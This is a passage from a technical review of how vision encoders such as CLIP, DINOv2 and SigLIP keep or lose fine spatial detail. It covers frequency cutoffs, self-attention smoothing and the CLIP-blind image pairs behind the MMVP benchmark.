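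| Stage | Cutoff in cycles per token |
|---|---|
| After the patch projection | 16 |
| Merging neighbouring patches, tested separately | 8.63 |
| After the full encoder | 0.77 |

A span of 32 pixels can hold at most 16 cycles, so the patch projection keeps detail that averaging over positions would hide. By the end of the encoder, a linear formula can reconstruct only waves about as wide as a token or wider. This is close to the limit given by the decimation argument. ResNet-50 also has one position per 32 pixels in its last feature map, and its cutoff is 3.5 cycles across seven positions, or 0.5 cycles per position.

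The simple account therefore does better when the test requires recovering the exact wave. The result is compatible with *Beyond Compression*, because a feature can record how strong a texture is without recording where its stripes fall. However, the two experiments used different encoders, and a nonlinear method might recover finer waves from the same tokens. The cutoff also rises with the width of the input. At 0.77 cycles per token, it is about 5 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide and about 25 across one 1,024 pixels wide.

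### Classifying photographs from fine detail alone

Another approach is to remove the coarse structure and check whether the features are still useful. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) filtered out everything below 32 cycles per image, trained a linear classifier on the features of 16 filtered images per class, and tested it on other filtered images. The table shows averages over 11 datasets, from everyday objects to aircraft models and satellite images. SigLIP, like CLIP, was trained on captioned images, and DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2.

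| Encoder | Accuracy from high frequencies | Share of accuracy on complete images |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1% | 65% |
| DINOv2 | 49.5% | 60% |
| SigLIP | 44.7% | 54% |
| CLIP | 36.7% | 49% |

For an image 224 pixels wide, the filter removes only about 6% of the waves, but under the usual power law these hold about 70% of the power. Even CLIP keeps half of its accuracy without them, so all four encoders use some fine detail. High-pass images still show outlines, so the classifiers could have used object shapes as well as textures.

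The DINO models keep more of their accuracy than the two trained with captions. Bensaid and colleagues conclude that vision-language encoders carry less high-frequency information. They point out that adding DINOv3's features to SigLIP's helped most on aircraft (12.3 percentage points) and satellite images (4.7 points), where small details can separate the classes.

The filtering test alone doesn't establish that the weakness is specific to fine detail. CLIP may be less robust to any drastic change to an image, and Bensaid and colleagues report no accuracies for low-pass images that would rule this out. The training data are another possible cause. DINOv2's developers collected web images that resembled the training images of many of these datasets, and DINOv3's developers used a similar method. The benefit of adding DINOv3's features also varies among encoders trained with captions. With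 16 examples per class, adding them raised accuracy on complete images by 6.5 points for CLIP but by only 0.6 for PE-Core-L, a newer and larger vision-language encoder.

### Does self-attention remove fine detail?

Vision transformers exchange information between tokens through self-attention, and some researchers blame this step for the loss of detail. Each token receives a weighted average of all the tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1, multiplied by a learned value matrix. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proves that repeating such averages makes the differences between tokens vanish relative to their mean. The paper therefore calls self-attention a low-pass filter, but it defines the term unusually narrowly. Only the mean may survive repeated filtering, so a filter that kept several coarse waves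 indefinitely would not qualify.

The theorem covers only the averaging. A transformer also has residual connections, and its value weights can be negative. Suppose two tokens have the values 3 and 1, and each gives a weight of 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to the other.

| Operation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average only | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.8 |
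| Input plus average | 5.4 | 2.6 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Input minus average (value weight −1) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |

With a residual connection, the difference grows in absolute terms but falls from 100% to 70% of the mean. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections keep differences from vanishing, but argue that the differences are still diluted. This dilution depends on the value weights. With a weight of −1 (last row), the block removes the mean and keeps part of the difference, so it acts as a high-pass filter.

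Their bound on the effect of a single attention layer is also too loose to show that differences shrink in practice. Even without a residual connection, for 256 tokens and attention scores between −1 and 1, it guarantees shrinkage only if the spectral norm of the value matrix is below about 0.37.

*Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) shows that smoothing depends on the value and projection weights and is not inevitable, even in existing pretrained models. *Spec²R* (2026) finds a clear exception in DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, whose maps of patch tokens gain fine spatial variation from block to block. The maps of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, increasingly follow the outlines of objects instead. The low-pass description is still in use, for example in *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision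 Transformer* (2025).

Fine texture can survive even complete smoothing, because the frequencies in this argument describe how features change from one patch to the next, and each token can encode the texture inside its own patch. If a piece of cloth has the same weave everywhere, its patch tokens are nearly identical, so averaging them preserves whatever they encode about the weave. Averaging does more damage to the layout of the picture, such as which half is in shadow, even though the layout is coarse.

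The same distinction matters for a finding by Cui, Su and colleagues (August 2026). In *HAFI-VLM*, they arranged the patch tokens of three encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised vision transformer) in their original grid and measured how much of the features' power lay in low, middle and high frequency bands at each layer. Each encoder had its own profile, which hardly changed across six benchmarks with very different images. Training the whole encoder further on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, also barely altered the profile. They call this spectral response rigidity.

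An encoder that receives only the image produces the same tokens whatever the question is. Cui and colleagues infer from this that it can't adapt to the frequencies a question requires. But a stable profile of token frequencies doesn't show which image frequencies are missing, because training could change what each token records about fine detail without changing how the total power divides between the bands.

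Their remedy feeds descriptions of the image's low, middle and high frequencies into the encoder and weights them according to the question. LLaVA-1.5, an early open vision-language model built on CLIP, then answered 68.5% of TextVQA questions correctly, up from 58.2%. Further training in the same settings without the additional frequencies gave 64.3%, so the new components account for 4.2 points of the gain. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL, the corresponding gain was only 1.0 point, from 85.2% to 86.2%.

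### Photographs to which CLIP gives similar features

A more direct way to find collapse is to look for ordinary photographs that an encoder fails to separate. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a large collection of web images, for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images whose feature vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For vectors of length 1, these thresholds correspond to a distance of less than 0.32 in CLIP and more than 0.89 in DINOv2.

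Researchers inspected the pairs and wrote questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. *ESC* (2026) explains that both images in a pair come with the same question and options but require different answers, so a model can't succeed by guessing from the wording. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. Random guessing therefore gets 25% of pairs, while a model that gives the same answer to both images gets none. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly.

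*Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) used a similar method on COCO, selecting image pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.9 and a DINOv2 similarity of at most 0.55. Both searches use DINOv2 as the reference, so they can only find differences that its features record. Neither looked for pairs that DINOv2 places close together and CLIP separates, so the results show that CLIP has such failures but not that DINOv2 has fewer.

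These are natural photographs, unlike the altered images from the gradient searches, so a detector could encounter such pairs in normal use. If one photograph of a pair is familiar and the other is novel, a detector that scores an image by its CLIP similarity to the nearest familiar image gives the novel one a score of at least 0.95. The two vectors are still distinct at 0.95, but if familiar photographs are varied, a threshold loose enough to accept them would probably accept the novel one too.

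### The patches keep what the summary loses

These searches compare images using one vector per image. CLIP's encoder also produces a token for every patch, and vision-language models usually use those tokens. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) compared CLIP with three vision-language models that contain the same encoder with the same frozen weights. They tested all four on MMVP, rewritten as captions, and on controlled photographs of one object to the left or right of another.

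| Pairs correct | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Phi-3-V | LLaMA-3-V | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 14.0% | 36.0% | 30.7% | 50.0% | 25% |
| Left or right of another object | 1.9% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 25% |

CLIP's 1.9% means it almost always matched both photographs to the same caption. The other three models used the same encoder and were nearly perfect, so the encoder must have recorded the objects' positions.

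Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only CLIP's summary token instead of all 576 patch tokens. It solved 8.7% of the left-or-right pairs, while a version trained the same way with the patch tokens solved 68.9%. The summary token had either lost the positions or stored them in a form that the model could not learn to use. Global averaging has a similar effect in convolutional networks, because it can make images indistinguishable even when their spatial maps differ.

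A model needs a good way to use patch tokens, not just access to them. When Li and colleagues gave CLIP its own patch tokens and information about their order, its score rose only from 1.9% to 22.3%. A novelty detector that uses patch tokens instead of the summary likewise has access to more differences, but it must then distinguish unusual arrangements from the many ordinary ones.

MMVP results therefore depend on both the encoder and the system that uses its features. They also depend on the scoring method. LLaVA-1.5 scored below 25% in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, which evaluated the models' answers to the original questions, but 36.0% when Li and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigned to different captions. GPT-4V, one of the strongest models at the time, did better than guessing but still scored more than 50 percentage points below people.

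All these scores come from 2023 and 2024 models that have since been replaced by much more capable ones, so they are evidence about CLIP's features, not about the visual abilities of current systems. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) still uses the benchmark to test fine-grained vision, and *Mind What Matters for Reasoning* (2026) treats a higher score as a sign that a model really uses the image. A high score today would not show that the encoder's summary had stopped merging these pairs, because a better language model can get more information from the same patch tokens.

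### Are these differences a matter of frequency?

Fan, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *The Prism Hypothesis*, give a modern version of the simple account, in which low frequencies carry the overall meaning of an image and high frequencies carry local detail. If CLIP kept only the low frequencies, its blind pairs should differ mainly in small details. *Eyes Wide Shut?* sorted the differences into nine types and tested how well encoders matched images with short descriptions, using 15 pairs for each type. The table gives the percentage of pairs correct for two encoders at two image sizes, with each pair worth 6.7 points.

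| What differs | CLIP, 224 pixels | CLIP, 336 pixels | SigLIP, 224 pixels | SigLIP, 384 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 13.3 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Presence of a feature | 13.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| State or condition | 20.0 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| Number of objects | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| Relative position | 13.3 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 20.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
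| Physical structure | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| Text | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Viewpoint | 13.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Average | 19.3 | 20.0 | 37.8 | 37.0 |

Two of the rows fit the frequency account. An object's overall colour is mostly a coarse property, and it is the easiest type in three of the four columns. Text depends on fine strokes, and both encoders handle it badly.

A loss of fine detail doesn't explain the poor results for orientation and relative position. When the four-pixel image P from the beginning was mirrored, it moved √40 units, and 36 of the 40 squared units were in the coarse left-against-right wave. A large dog turning around also changes the coarse structure of a photograph, yet the scores for orientation are about as low as those for text. The strength of each frequency band stays almost the same when the dog turns, so features that record strength but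 discard phase would miss the change at any frequency.

SigLIP's 384-pixel version receives almost three times as many pixels as its 224-pixel version, but its average score is slightly lower, and its score on text rises by only one pair. If missing detail were the main obstacle, the extra pixels should have helped more, unless the smaller images already showed everything needed to answer.

*SMSP* (2026) describes failures that more directly contradict the simple account, in which networks keep the lower frequencies. Vision-language models have difficulty with illusions that hide a large character in a detailed scene, even though the character lies mainly in the lower frequencies and the scene adds middle and high ones. The paper attributes this difficulty to attention that favours regions with fine detail. The models could therefore fail even if the encoder's features still contained the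 character.

The training objective may explain the blind pairs better than frequency does. *Eyes Wide Shut?* suggests that CLIP captures the general meaning of an image at the expense of visual details. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits the photograph whichever way the dog faces, so CLIP rarely needs to record the direction to match images to captions. An extractor trained on the sign(x₁) problem discards x₂ for the same reason, however much x₂ differs. Colour appears in many captions, which would explain the high scores in the colour row just as well as frequency would.

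The 150 pairs can't separate the two explanations, because two unrelated photographs usually differ in many frequencies at once. The controlled left-or-right photographs would work better. Swapping only the coarse bands between the two images of a pair, and then only the fine ones, would show how far each set moves CLIP's summary vector. Repeating this with pairs that differ in colour would show whether CLIP responds to coarse differences in general or mainly to those that captions mention.
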